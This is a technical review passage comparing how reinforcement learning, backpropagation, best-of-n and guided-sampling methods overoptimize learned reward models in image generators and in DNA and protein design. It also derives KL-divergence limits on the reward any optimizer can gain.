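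## Experiments with equal budgets or an independent true reward

Tighkhorshid and colleagues ran four comparisons of PPO and backpropagation with the same reward, starting weights, training data and number of epochs, and PPO produced better images in all four. But they compared the methods after equal training, not at equal proxy reward, so backpropagation may have overoptimized or may have learned less. In experiments on DNA, however, reinforcement learning did more damage than backpropagation, as measured by an independent test.

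### The same reward and budget for both optimizers

Tighkhorshid and colleagues trained a copy of an image generator (the student) to match the original (the teacher) in fewer denoising steps. One teacher makes small pictures of ImageNet categories in 256 steps, and its student takes eight. The other teacher, Stable Diffusion 1.5, takes 50 steps, and its student takes five. Teacher and student start from the same noise and the same label or caption, and the reward is the similarity between their finished images. Frozen neural networks called encoders turn each image into a list of numbers, and the reward compares the lists. One version uses only CLIP, and the other averages the similarities from four encoders.

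The held-out measure is the Fréchet inception distance (FID) between the student's images and real photographs, where lower is better. The table gives the mean FID, with the standard deviation across random seeds in brackets.

| Images and reward | Before training | PPO | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, CLIP | 35.04 | 18.84 (2.01) | 21.72 (1.33) |
| ImageNet, four encoders | 35.04 | 18.60 (1.63) | 19.76 (0.24) |
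| COCO, CLIP | 31.45 | 27.42 (0.84) | 31.82 (0.24) |
| COCO, four encoders | 31.45 | 26.36 (0.78) | 29.56 (0.57) |

On COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, PPO's lead is several times the standard deviations. The lead is less certain on ImageNet, where with four encoders it is 1.2 points, smaller than the standard deviation of PPO's results. Tighkhorshid and colleagues also report four measures of realism and variety. PPO did better in 14 of the 16 comparisons on these measures, and backpropagation did better in the other two, both on COCO with four encoders.

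With the CLIP reward on COCO, backpropagation left FID slightly worse than before training. The comparison doesn't include the reward that backpropagation reached, so we can't tell whether the reward rose, which would make this overoptimization, or barely moved because backpropagation learned little from the 320 images in the budget.

Tighkhorshid and colleagues name two differences between the methods besides the kind of gradient. PPO trained with fresh noise at every step, whereas backpropagation used a sampler that adds noise only at the start, so backpropagation lacked the smoothing that policy noise provides. The backward pass also covered only the last steps, as many as fit into 80 gigabytes of memory.

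On ImageNet, PPO's learning rate was also three times as high as backpropagation's. PPO went over each batch four times, so it made 400 updates from 3,200 images, while backpropagation would have made 100 if it used each batch once. PPO had a KL penalty on ImageNet but not on COCO, where its lead was larger, so the penalty can't explain the whole result.

Training every method for the same length is a less obvious problem. Because the reward keeps rising after quality has stopped improving, Tighkhorshid and colleagues chose the length for each dataset using FID on a separate set of images. A length that suits PPO may not suit backpropagation, which usually needs far fewer images to raise a reward. In the image experiments of Lee and colleagues, who introduced DAV, DRaFT reached its last usable aesthetic score of 7.22 in 1.7 GPU-hours, while DDPO took 72 GPU-hours to reach 6.84. If backpropagation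 also peaked early in the distillation runs, the table reports its results after its images had begun to get worse. Comparing the best FID from each run would show whether PPO also has the higher peak.

On ImageNet, changing PPO's settings could shift FID by more than switching to backpropagation did. When Tighkhorshid and colleagues trained all the student's weights instead of small added matrices, and loosened PPO's clipping, FID rose from about 19 to about 30. Using the encoder DINOv3 alone as the reward gave an FID of 33, although results varied by about 10 points across seeds. On COCO, PPO was much less sensitive to the reward. Its FID stayed between 26.4 and 28.0 with all 12 encoder-based rewards, and both backpropagation results fell outside that range.

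### PPO past its training budget

PPO also exploited these rewards when training continued. In 20-epoch runs on COCO, most of the increase in reward came in the first ten epochs, and every encoder-based reward peaked between epochs 12 and 17. Tighkhorshid and colleagues continued one run to 50 epochs and show how a single image changed. It stayed stable for a few epochs after the 20th and then deteriorated, and by epoch 35 it had structured artifacts that the reward did not penalize. PPO had trained on only 560 images by then, at 16 per epoch. This is one example judged by eye, but it suggests that reinforcement learning can overoptimize after very few samples when the generator needs only a small change to get a high reward.

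On ImageNet, the same rewards stayed useful for longer. Tighkhorshid and colleagues attribute this to the smaller images, which give the optimizer a smaller space to search. The KL penalty in the ImageNet runs could also have delayed the decline.

They attribute the artifacts to encoders discarding most of the information in an image. A color image of 64 by 64 pixels consists of 12,288 numbers. If an encoder reduces them to 768, a tiny change to the image in any of at least 11,520 independent directions leaves the encoder's output, and therefore the reward, almost exactly the same. Once the student matches the teacher in everything the encoder measures, further training can change the image in these directions with almost no effect on the reward. Adding encoders leaves fewer such directions, which may be why the four-encoder reward gave the lowest FID on both datasets.

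This explanation fits PPO better than backpropagation. The reward's gradient has no component along directions that leave the reward unchanged, so following the gradient exactly would not move an image along them. PPO's noisy updates push in all directions, including these. Backpropagation could still drift along them, because changing the network's weights to improve one feature of an image also changes others. But it can overoptimize more directly, by making pixel changes that raise the similarity score without making the two images look more alike. The two methods might damage images in different ways even with the same encoders. Tighkhorshid and colleagues show no long backpropagation run that could test this.

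Results might also differ for a model of human preferences, because the image with the highest possible aesthetic score may be a bad one. Here, the highest possible reward goes to an exact copy of the teacher's image, which is a good image.

### Limited queries to a true scorer

Kang and colleagues studied the case in which the true scorer has no usable gradient and can score only a limited number of images. They used the LAION aesthetic score as this scorer, which they call the oracle. Methods that need a gradient must train a surrogate to predict the oracle's scores, in this case a small network on top of a frozen CLIP encoder. Each of the experiment's four rounds went like this:

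1. Generate images with the current generator.
2. Ask the oracle to score them. The number of images grew from 1,024 in the first round to 8,192 in the last, for a total of 15,360.
3. Retrain the surrogate on all the scores collected so far.
4. Fine-tune the generator against the surrogate.

The surrogate's score is therefore a proxy reward and the oracle's score is a gold reward, because the oracle labelled the surrogate's training data.

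Kang and colleagues tested two pathwise methods, their own SQDF and the earlier SEIKO. SEIKO backpropagates the surrogate's score through a random number of denoising steps and has a KL penalty. Both methods add a bonus for images about which the surrogate is uncertain, so that the next round of queries will be more informative. The "bootstrap" versions measure uncertainty by the disagreement among four networks trained on resampled data, and the "UCB" versions calculate it from the surrogate's last layer. The bonus is the opposite of Coste and colleagues' penalty on disagreement, and it could lead the generator toward the surrogate's errors until the next round corrects them.

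PPO trained directly on the oracle's scores, with a KL penalty and the same number of queries. All the methods trained on 45 animals. The table shows results for six other animals, with standard deviations across three seeds in brackets.

| Method | Aesthetic score (oracle) | Diversity (DreamSim) | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with KL penalty | 6.63 (0.45) | 0.44 (0.15) | −1.35 (1.30) |
| SEIKO, bootstrap | 7.80 (0.11) | 0.24 (0.13) | −1.69 (0.64) |
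| SEIKO, UCB | 7.49 (0.18) | 0.32 (0.24) | −1.08 (0.96) |
| SQDF, bootstrap | 7.87 (0.11) | 0.53 (0.02) | 1.14 (0.08) |
| SQDF, UCB | 7.87 (0.15) | 0.54 (0.04) | 1.10 (0.12) |

Both pathwise methods ended with higher oracle scores than PPO, although surrogate errors could not affect PPO. SEIKO raised the oracle score by at least two points, from about 5.5 before training. If it had mainly exploited the surrogate's errors, its images would have scored well on the surrogate but badly with the oracle. Retraining the surrogate on newly generated images probably helped, because it corrects errors soon after the optimizer finds them. These are final scores, so the oracle score may still have peaked and fallen within a round.

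Images from both SEIKO and PPO nevertheless stopped matching their captions. The original generator had an ImageReward of about 0.9 on the training animals. Both methods optimized a target that ignores the caption. PPO used neither the reward's gradient nor a surrogate, so this kind of damage can occur without either.

We estimate that, relative to the original generator's results on the training animals, PPO lost about 1.9 points of ImageReward for each point of aesthetic score it gained, while SEIKO lost 1.0 to 1.1. This is weak evidence that PPO did more harm at the same score, because PPO's three runs varied so much that one standard error either way puts its loss anywhere from 1.3 to 2.6.

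Access to the gradient doesn't by itself cause the damage either. SQDF and SEIKO differentiate the same kind of surrogate. SQDF reached a slightly higher oracle score, but its ImageReward was more than two points higher. How a method uses the gradient must therefore matter a great deal.

The experiment doesn't show which feature of SQDF was responsible. SQDF's KL penalty had a coefficient of 1, compared with 0.01 for SEIKO and 0.2 for PPO. The methods apply the penalty differently, so the coefficients aren't strictly comparable, but a hundredfold difference could account for much of the gap between SQDF and SEIKO. The penalty explains PPO's result less well, since PPO's coefficient was 20 times SEIKO's and its images matched their captions about as badly.

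An equal number of queries also doesn't mean an equal amount of optimization. In these runs, PPO learned only from images that the oracle had scored, while SEIKO and SQDF could generate more images and score them with the surrogate. SQDF ran 20 training iterations per round and SEIKO ran five. Training PPO on the surrogate as well would separate the effect of the gradient from the effect of having a surrogate, but Kang and colleagues did not run this comparison.

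### DNA and protein design

In biology, researchers can check optimized designs with models trained on different kinds of measurements than the proxy was. Such a model and the proxy are less likely to share errors than two image scorers built on the same network.

In *Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models via Reward Optimization*, Wang, Uehara and colleagues (2024) designed enhancers, stretches of DNA that increase gene activity. Their diffusion model starts with 200 masked positions and gradually fills in DNA letters. Their method, DRAKES, uses Gumbel-softmax sampling, as GRADE does for text, to backpropagate the reward through the later generation steps. It also includes a KL penalty.

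The training data are laboratory measurements of enhancer activity for about 700,000 DNA sequences. Wang and colleagues split the data by chromosome into two parts and trained a network on each to predict activity. One network supplied the reward and the other evaluated the designs. A separate classifier, trained on different measurements, predicted whether the designed DNA would be accessible to the cell's machinery, as an active enhancer should be. Wang and colleagues also measured how closely the frequencies of three-letter strings in the designs correlated with those in the most active natural sequences.

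| Generator | Predicted activity | Predicted accessible | Correlation with natural enhancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.17 | 1.5% | −0.06 |
| DRAKES without KL penalty | 6.44 | 82.5% | 0.31 |
| DRAKES with KL penalty | 5.61 | 92.5% | 0.89 |

Removing the KL penalty raised the designs' scores from the second activity network but lowered the share with accessible DNA by ten percentage points. Training the second network on separate data was therefore not enough to reveal the overoptimization. Wang and colleagues explain that the two parts of the data still contained many similar sequences. The two networks also have the same architecture and were trained on the same kind of measurement, so they may well make the same mistakes. In a test like Bai and colleagues', which also split one dataset in two, quality could therefore begin to fall before the second model's score stops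 rising.

The accessibility classifier is a learned model too, and Wang and colleagues left laboratory tests of the designs for future work.

The second task was to design proteins that fold into a given shape and are also stable. The reward was predicted stability. A design succeeded if it was stable and its shape, as predicted by a separate program, was close enough to the target.

| Generator | Predicted stable | Correct predicted shape | Both |
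|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 36.6% | 90.9% | 34.4% |
| DRAKES without KL penalty | 100% | 34.1% | 34.1% |
| DRAKES with KL penalty | 86.4% | 91.8% | 78.6% |

Fine-tuning without the penalty didn't change the success rate. Most of the original designs had the right shape but weren't stable. After fine-tuning, all of the designs were stable, but most had the wrong shape.

The median stability score from the evaluation model was almost the same with the penalty (1.10) as without it (1.11), but the same pathwise optimizer more than doubled the success rate with the penalty and left it unchanged without it. The penalty appears to have helped more here than in Gao and colleagues' language-model runs, where it had much the same effect on gold reward as stopping early.

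Wang and colleagues also tested a sampling-based search with the original DNA generator, but they did not test reinforcement learning. The search repeatedly drops unpromising partial sequences and copies promising ones. It reached a predicted activity of 4.15, and 39.9% of its designs were accessible. DRAKES did better on both measures.

Lee and colleagues added reinforcement learning to the DNA test. They compared DRAKES with DDPO, with their own method DAV, and with VIDD, another method they class as reinforcement learning. The table gives means over six seeds, with standard deviations in brackets. Diversity is the average number of single-letter edits needed to turn one design into another, and it was 112 before fine-tuning.

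| Method | Predicted activity | Predicted accessible | Diversity | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRAKES | 6.05 (1.09) | 78% (35) | 90 (16) | 43 hours |
| DDPO | 7.51 (0.05) | 13% (27) | 49 (14) | 14 hours |
| VIDD | 7.31 (0.09) | 55% (43) | 64 (10) | 16 hours |
| DAV | 7.71 (0.26) | 55% (11) | 88 (4) | 15 hours |

DDPO's designs had higher predicted activity than DRAKES's, but far fewer were accessible. Results varied widely between seeds, but the difference in accessibility is about 3.6 times its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance. DDPO also lost much more diversity. These results go against the usual claim that backpropagation overoptimizes more.

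DDPO pushed the score much further than DRAKES did, so the comparison is not at equal activity. DRAKES might have lost as much accessibility if it had reached 7.5. DRAKES also includes a KL penalty, which standard DDPO does not. The penalty may not have worked well in these runs, because the correlation with natural enhancers was only 0.23 for DRAKES, closer to the 0.31 that Wang and colleagues found without the penalty than to the 0.89 they found with it.

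DDPO, VIDD and DAV can be compared more directly because their activity scores are within 0.4 of one another. DAV, which uses the reward's gradient to guide its search, had higher activity than DDPO and about four times its share of accessible designs. VIDD had the same share as DAV, but its results varied so much that its advantage over DDPO is less certain. If that advantage is real, reinforcement learning methods can differ from one another as much as methods that use the gradient differ from those that don't.

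Backpropagation also isn't always faster. DDPO reached a higher score than DRAKES in a third of the training time. The times cover complete runs with each method's recommended settings, so DRAKES may have reached its final score before its run ended, but they show no sign of the large speed advantage that backpropagation has on images.

### Searching for designs directly

Concern about following the gradients of learned scorers predates the fine-tuning of image generators. Lee and colleagues attribute backpropagation's overoptimization to sharp, brittle gradients, citing research on offline design optimization. In this field, researchers train a model on a fixed set of designs and their measured values to predict the value of new ones, then search for the design with the highest prediction. Benchmarks such as Design-Bench then score the proposed designs with a separate test function, which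 is a simulator or a complete table of measurements for some tasks and another learned model for others.

*Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2021) proposes a way to make the predictor harder to exploit. During training, the method modifies designs from the data by taking several steps of gradient ascent on the current predictor, which may greatly overestimate the values of the resulting designs. The training objective lowers the predictions for these designs while still fitting the measured values.

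Suppose gradient ascent turns a design with a measured value of 5 into one with a predicted value of 9 and a true value of 4. Lowering the prediction would keep a later search from choosing this worse design. But if the true value were 8, the method would still lower the prediction, and the search might miss a real improvement. The method therefore gives up some possible gains to avoid large errors.

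The method relies on gradient ascent being good at finding inputs that the predictor overrates. This supports the view that gradients can exploit a learned predictor, but it doesn't show that a sampling-based search would exploit it less at the same predicted value. To find out, researchers would need to run both searches on one predictor until they reached the same predicted value, then compare the true values of the inputs they found.

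The answer might not apply to image generators. Gradient ascent on a design can change each part of it freely, and without a penalty the result can drift far from realistic designs. A fine-tuned generator can change its outputs only through weights they all share, so it may be unable to exploit some of the reward model's errors that a direct search could.

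## Best-of-n, particle search and gradient guidance with a fixed image model

When the image generator's weights stay fixed, light use of the reward's gradient reduces image quality no more, or only slightly more, than best-of-n does at the same proxy reward. In one study, however, using the gradient more heavily reduced quality much more than selecting among more images did. No published study seems to have tested both kinds of method on the same reward model past the point where further optimization starts to lower quality.

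Optimizers are easier to compare fairly with a fixed image model than with fine-tuning. Every method starts from the same generator and spends its compute on one image at a time, so researchers don't have to match learning rates or epochs, and optimizing one image can't make another worse. They can measure compute in calls to the denoising network per finished image. With 25 denoising steps, best-of-20 uses 500 calls. This count usually ignores the backward passes that gradient methods need, which favors those methods somewhat.

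Fine-tuning itself may also do damage. Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Test-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-Optimization*, ran an experiment much like Kang and colleagues' test with limited queries to an aesthetic oracle. SEIKO again fine-tuned the generator against a surrogate, while their own method, DAS, left the generator's weights fixed and followed a surrogate's gradient only during sampling. With 1,024 queries each, the two reached similar oracle scores (6.88 for SEIKO and 6.77 for DAS), but ImageReward was −0.31 for SEIKO and 1.25 for DAS. DAS also discards weak candidates during sampling, so the fixed weights may not explain the whole gap.

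### Four ways to optimize one image

Best-of-n uses the reward model only to choose among n finished images, so the scores never influence how an image develops.

Particle search, which statisticians call sequential Monte Carlo (SMC), uses the reward earlier:

1. Start K images, called particles, from independent noise.
2. Denoise all of them for a few steps.
3. Predict the clean image that each is heading toward, and score the prediction.
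4. Draw K new particles from the old ones, with probabilities proportional to exp(estimated reward / α). With α = 0.5, an estimate one point higher makes a particle 7.4 times as likely to be drawn. The search copies strong particles and drops weak ones.
5. Repeat until the images are finished. The copies drift apart because each later step adds fresh noise.

A greedier version, SVDD, draws several candidates for the next step and keeps only the best.

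Gradient guidance follows a single image and adds a push to every denoising step:

x_{t−1} = μ_θ(x_t, c, t) + λ_t ∇r(x̂₀) + σ_t ε

The gradient gives the direction in which to change the noisy image x_t so that the predicted clean image x̂₀ scores higher, and λ_t scales the change. The best-known version of this method is diffusion posterior sampling (DPS).

The fourth method is gradient ascent on the noise. It draws the noise, runs the whole sampler, scores the finished image, and uses the gradient of the score to adjust the noise. It then repeats the process from the adjusted noise. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) optimizes the noise injected during sampling. A related method, ReNO, uses generators that produce an image in one step, so each repetition takes little compute.

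DAS combines particle search with guidance and adds tempering, which gradually increases the weight on the estimated reward. At its usual setting, the weight reaches 8% of its full value after 10 of 100 steps, 49% after 50 and 100% after about 90.

### Gradient methods and best-of-20 on the same reward

The most detailed comparison comes from Hwang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *NoiseTilt*. They used FLUX, a recent image generator, with 45 animal captions and the aesthetic score as the proxy. Their own method, NTRK, also follows the reward's gradient, but it first alters the gradient until it resembles ordinary random noise, a step they call whitening. It then mixes the result w into the noise of each denoising step:

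noise = √ρ w + √(1 − ρ) ε

The strength ρ runs from 0, which is ordinary sampling, to 1, where no fresh noise remains.

| Method | Network calls | Aesthetic score (proxy) | ImageReward | HPSv2 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 25 | 6.03 | 1.05 | 0.276 | 0.2144 |
| Best-of-20 | 500 | 6.73 | 1.14 | 0.289 | 0.2197 |
| DPS, best of 20 | 500 | 6.76 | 1.06 | 0.286 | 0.2191 |
| DAS | 500 | 6.94 | 1.06 | 0.286 | 0.2183 |
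| SVDD | 500 | 7.14 | 1.03 | 0.281 | 0.2177 |
| NTRK, ρ = 0.03 | 25 | 6.74 | 1.31 | 0.298 | 0.2212 |
| NTRK, ρ = 0.1 | 25 | 7.11 | 1.24 | 0.296 | 0.2205 |
| NTRK, ρ = 0.2 | 25 | 7.33 | 1.34 | 0.298 | 0.2204 |
| NTRK, ρ = 0.5 | 25 | 7.59 | 1.16 | 0.292 | 0.2177 |
| NTRK, ρ = 1 | 25 | 7.76 | 0.96 | 0.279 | 0.2142 |

Best-of-20 with and without DPS ended at almost the same aesthetic score, so those two rows are close to a matched-proxy comparison. Guidance did slightly worse on all three held-out scores in the table. The proxy scores also happened to match in a second experiment, which used PickScore as the proxy and 100 more complex captions. Both methods reached a PickScore of about 0.215. ImageReward was 0.69 without guidance and 0.63 with it, while HPSv2 was the same. The results have no error bars, and differences this small could be noise.

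NTRK at ρ = 0.03 matches the aesthetic score of best-of-20 and has higher held-out scores, with a twentieth of the network calls. The reward's gradient probably doesn't account for all of this. When Hwang and colleagues skipped the whitening step, the aesthetic score rose only to 6.24, yet ImageReward rose to 1.29 and HPSv2 to 0.298. Much of the improvement on other scorers therefore came with hardly any gain in the proxy, perhaps because the method changes how much noise each step receives. A fairer test would apply best-of-n to images made with the same altered noise.

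The lower rows show a turning point for a gradient method, though its position depends on the scorer. ImageReward is highest at an aesthetic score of 7.33, and PickScore at 6.74. Beyond 7.45, which NTRK reached at ρ = 0.3, all the held-out scores fall, and at full strength ImageReward and PickScore are below where they started.

Hwang and colleagues also applied best-of-20 to NTRK's images. At the default ρ = 0.3, a single image had an aesthetic score of 7.45 and an ImageReward of 1.26. Choosing the best of 20 such images raised the aesthetic score by 0.51 and lowered ImageReward by 0.09. Raising ρ to 1 instead raised the aesthetic score by only 0.31 and lowered ImageReward by 0.30. For each point gained in aesthetic score, the proxy reward, the stronger gradient lowered ImageReward more than five times as much as selection did. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that a gradient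 method can overoptimize sooner than sampling. However, it comes from one generator and one proxy, and selection used 20 times as many network calls.

The ranking of gradient guidance and search also changed with the reward model. On the aesthetic task, SVDD, which uses no gradient, had much lower held-out scores than NTRK at about the same aesthetic score. With PickScore as the proxy, SVDD reached 0.220 and a single NTRK image reached 0.222, but SVDD had a higher ImageReward (0.76 against 0.53) and a higher HPSv2.

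### Search without gradients can overoptimize too

With a large budget, a search that scores candidates during denoising can raise the proxy further than best-of-n does with the same number of reward evaluations. *Training-free Diffusion Model Alignment with Sampling Demons* (2024) reports that the best of 1,440 images from the generator SDXL had a median PickScore of 0.243, up from 0.222. The search reached 0.253 with 1,440 candidates. The comparison doesn't include a second measure of quality.

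Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that designed DNA with DRAKES, do report other measures in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*. They optimized ImageReward with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and compared best-of-n with FK-Steering, a form of particle search, and with their own method, TRI-TSMC, which trains a small network on earlier samples to steer later ones. GenEval is the share of images that correctly show what the caption asks for.

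| Method | Images | ImageReward (proxy) | HPS | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 1 | 0.233 | 0.246 | 0.428 |
| Best-of-n | 4 | 0.750 | 0.267 | 0.599 |
| FK-Steering | 4 | 0.718 | 0.261 | 0.553 |
| Best-of-n | 8 | 0.945 | 0.276 | 0.670 |
| FK-Steering | 8 | 0.930 | 0.270 | 0.630 |
| TRI-TSMC | 4, in two rounds | 0.979 | 0.270 | 0.601 |

At these small budgets, FK-Steering did not raise the proxy reward more than best-of-n did. With eight images, the two had nearly the same proxy reward, and best-of-n did better on both other measures. TRI-TSMC had the highest proxy reward but a lower GenEval score than either. Steering unfinished images therefore seems to slightly lower scores on the other measures. However, the HPS column gives a "best-of-K" score, which may be the highest HPS among the K images instead of the HPS of the image with the highest ImageReward score. If so,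 it favors best-of-n, because independent images vary more than copies of a few successful particles.

At larger budgets, particle search can visibly overoptimize the reward model. In *Diffusion Tree Sampling*, Jain, Sareen and colleagues (2025) optimized the aesthetic score with Stable Diffusion 1.5, using up to 100,000 network calls per caption, enough for best-of-2,000. FK-Steering, a particle search method, scored highest at every budget, but its images were overoptimized for every caption. Jain and colleagues judged this by eye and did not report a held-out score for it.

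Jain and colleagues' own method builds a tree of partly denoised images. It finishes an image from each new branch, scores it, and passes the score back to the earlier branching points, so that choices made at noisy steps depend on the rewards of finished images. The value of a branch reflects all the images below it, so one rare high score counts for less than it would if the search kept only the maximum. Jain and colleagues suggest that this is why the tree search's images kept matching their captions.

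Random search over the starting noise, which is the same as best-of-n, can also exploit a scorer. *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (Ma et al., 2025) calls this verifier hacking, where the verifier is the scorer that guides the search. In the paper's experiments, random search converged on the verifier's biases and the images became less varied. The problem was smaller in searches that stayed close to a promising starting point.

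### Why guidance falls short and noise optimization overshoots

Kim and colleagues found that guidance usually under-optimizes. They compared DPS and two similar methods with fine-tuning on the aesthetic score and on PickScore. The guidance methods kept their images varied and their held-out scores high but raised the proxy only a little. Researchers studying noise optimization, however, warn that it can reach high rewards with images that the original generator would essentially never produce.

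Guidance scores a clean image predicted from a noisy one, so it has the same bias at noisy steps as ReFL. Jain and colleagues measured the error on a two-dimensional problem with a known answer and found that the predictions were essentially random at the noisiest steps. Gradient updates based on these predictions partly cancel or move the image in useless directions, and guidance makes only one update per step.

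Noise optimization doesn't have this problem, because it scores the finished image and can repeat the update as many times as the compute budget allows. It can therefore keep raising the reward long after guidance has used all its steps, but the reward doesn't measure whether the optimized noise still resembles random noise.

Checking the length of the noise vector is a poor safeguard. FLUX starts from a vector of 65,536 random numbers, whose length is almost always close to 256. If the optimizer shifts this vector by 20 units in a direction at right angles to the original noise, its length rises only to 256.8, about one standard deviation above normal. But in that direction the noise is now about 20 standard deviations from its average, and we would expect to draw more than 10⁸⁸ samples before seeing this by chance. The generator has never trained on such noise, and best-of-n can't reach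 it, for the reason given in the theory section.

Hwang and colleagues tested how much this matters by replacing their whitening step with one that corrected only the noise's length. At an aesthetic score of 7.10, this version had an ImageReward of 0.89. With full whitening and a lower ρ, the aesthetic score was 7.11 and ImageReward was 1.24. Both versions followed the same reward's gradient to nearly the same score, so the difference in ImageReward comes from how they used the gradient. ReNO mainly penalizes noise of unusual length, while Direct Noise Optimization also penalizes unusual spatial patterns. These penalties discourage atypical noise but can't rule it out.

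*Test-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Null-Text Embedding Optimisation* optimizes the generator's internal representation of an empty caption instead of the noise. The generator normally uses this representation as a baseline for following the real caption. The idea is that changes to a text representation have to be meaningful, whereas changes to noise can raise the score through meaningless patterns.

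Guidance can also leave the normal range. Measured in units of the noise that the network expects at that step, its push is (λ_t/σ_t)∇r, which grows as λ_t rises or σ_t shrinks. A weak push keeps the image realistic but barely improves the score, while a strong one can improve the score a lot but make the image unrealistic. The label "under-optimizes" therefore partly reflects the chosen strength. Kim and colleagues based their choice of strength on the methods' official implementations and didn't report how the guidance methods behaved at higher strengths.

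In Jain and colleagues' results, DPS fails in both ways. They started from generators that make images of any kind and used a classifier's log-probability for one class as the reward, with a million network calls. The table gives the geometric mean of the probability that the classifier assigned to the requested class, and the FID between the generated images and real images of that class (lower is better).

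| Method | Digits: probability | Digits: FID | CIFAR-10: probability | CIFAR-10: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPS | 72% | 0.359 | 99.8% | 0.486 |
| Particle search | 99.8% | 0.060 | 90% | 0.313 |
| Particle search with guidance | 99.9% | 0.087 | 96% | 0.487 |
| DAS | 98% | 0.039 | 56% | 0.241 |
| Tree sampling | 98% | 0.014 | 74% | 0.195 |

On handwritten digits, DPS had the lowest reward and the worst FID. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, it had the highest reward and almost the worst FID. The CIFAR-10 classifier is right only about 85% of the time, and when it is wrong, it gives the true class a probability below one half. The probability it gives the true class could therefore average at most about 90% on real photographs. DPS reached 99.8%, so its images scored higher than real ones do.

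The methods also damaged the images in different ways. On CIFAR-10, DPS produced the most varied images, but they often looked unlike anything the original generator would make. Particle search produced plausible images that were too similar to each other. DPS would therefore look safer than particle search on a measure of diversity, but worse on a measure of realism.

Combining particle search with gradient guidance doesn't automatically help, as the third row shows. Kim and colleagues found that DAS without tempering had low ImageReward on the aesthetic task even with 32 particles, because it relied on poor estimates from the start. With tempering, four or eight particles were enough for both a high aesthetic score and high ImageReward.

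### The missing half of the comparison

Each existing experiment covers only part of the comparison. Hwang and colleagues ran a gradient method past its turning point, but ran best-of-n only at n = 20. Kim and colleagues ran best-of-n, plain particle search and DAS with up to 128 particles, using PickScore as the proxy and HPSv2 as the held-out reward. DAS scored higher on both throughout, and they mention no fall in HPSv2 for any method. But DAS combines the gradient with resampling, so its curve doesn't show the effect of the gradient alone. Jain and colleagues gave best-of-n a large enough budget to optimize much further, but included no gradient method in that experiment.

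The comparison still lacks a best-of-n curve that continues beyond the proxy reward at which the gradient method's held-out scores peak, with the same generator, captions and held-out scorers. Producing one looks feasible for the aesthetic task on FLUX. Best-of-20 raised the aesthetic score by 0.70. If scores for a given caption follow a normal distribution, their standard deviation is about 0.38, and best-of-n would need roughly 2,000 images per caption to reach 7.33, the aesthetic score at which NTRK's ImageReward peaked. Matching the 7.76 that NTRK reached at full strength would take a few hundred thousand images per caption. The smaller run could show whether best-of-n has already begun to lose quality at 7.33. Even the larger run might not reach a turning point.

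## How divergence budgets should be compared

A divergence budget limits how much reward any optimizer can gain, but two optimizers that use the same number of nats can produce very different outputs. With image generators, researchers often measure different quantities for different methods. Proxy reward is a better basis for comparing backpropagation, reinforcement learning and best-of-n, if researchers trace a whole curve for each method and also record KL divergence.

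### The most reward that K nats can bring

Suppose the rewards of the reference model's outputs follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ. An optimizer that moves K nats away from the reference model can raise the mean reward by at most

gain ≤ σ√(2K)

The proof uses the fact that KL divergence is never negative. Take any function f of the output, and let q be the distribution that reweights the reference model's outputs in proportion to e^f. Writing out the divergence of the optimized generator π from q gives

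0 ≤ KL(π ‖ q) = KL(π ‖ π_ref) − E_π[f] + log E_ref[e^f]

so E_π[f] is at most K + log E_ref[e^f]. Now let f be t(r − m), where r is the reward and t is any positive number. For a normal distribution, log E_ref[e^f] is t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The distribution q, called a tilted distribution, reaches this limit exactly. Here, tilting shifts the bell curve of rewards upward without changing its shape, and a shift of s standard deviations corresponds to a divergence of s²/2 nats. The tilted distribution is also the target of KL-penalized training. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) proves that expected reward minus output KL equals a constant minus the divergence from the tilted distribution. Perfect reinforcement learning and perfect backpropagation with the same penalty on output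 KL would therefore end at the same generator.

Best-of-n comes close to the limit. The table gives gains in standard deviations.

| n | KL (nats) | Average gain from best-of-n | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 3.44 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 4.27 | 4.47 |

At n = 1,000, best-of-n achieves 94% of the largest gain possible at the same KL divergence. A tilted distribution would need 5.25 nats to match best-of-n's gain, about 0.7 nats less than best-of-n uses.

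The limit applies to gold reward as well as proxy reward if both are normally distributed. By symmetry, it applies to decreases as well as increases. Six nats are enough to raise or lower gold reward by about 3.5 standard deviations, so a small budget doesn't guarantee good outputs.

If high rewards are more common than in a normal distribution, the limit no longer holds. With an exponential tail, for example, best-of-60,000 gains more than twice the limit. For rewards between 0 and R_max, *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) gives a limit of R_max√(K/2) that holds for any distribution. This limit is informative only below 2 nats, because at 2 nats it equals the full range of the reward.

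### Softer versions of best-of-n

A developer can make best-of-n less aggressive without drawing fewer samples. Soft best-of-n draws n samples and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(β × proxy reward). At β = 0 it ignores the reward, and as β grows it approaches ordinary best-of-n. Aminian and colleagues prove that

KL ≤ log( n / (1 + (n−1)e^{−βR_max}) )

With 1,000 samples, rewards between 0 and 1, and β = 2, the KL is at most 2.0 nats.

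*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) proposes Best-of-Poisson, which draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-n with that many samples. An output at quantile u of the proxy reward becomes (μu + 1)e^{μ(u−1)} times as likely as under the original model, which is close to the exponential weighting of a tilted distribution. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, Best-of-Poisson's KL divergence from the original model is at most 0.007 nats more than that of the tilted distribution with the same average reward. It could therefore be used to estimate what ideal KL-penalized training would achieve, without training a model.

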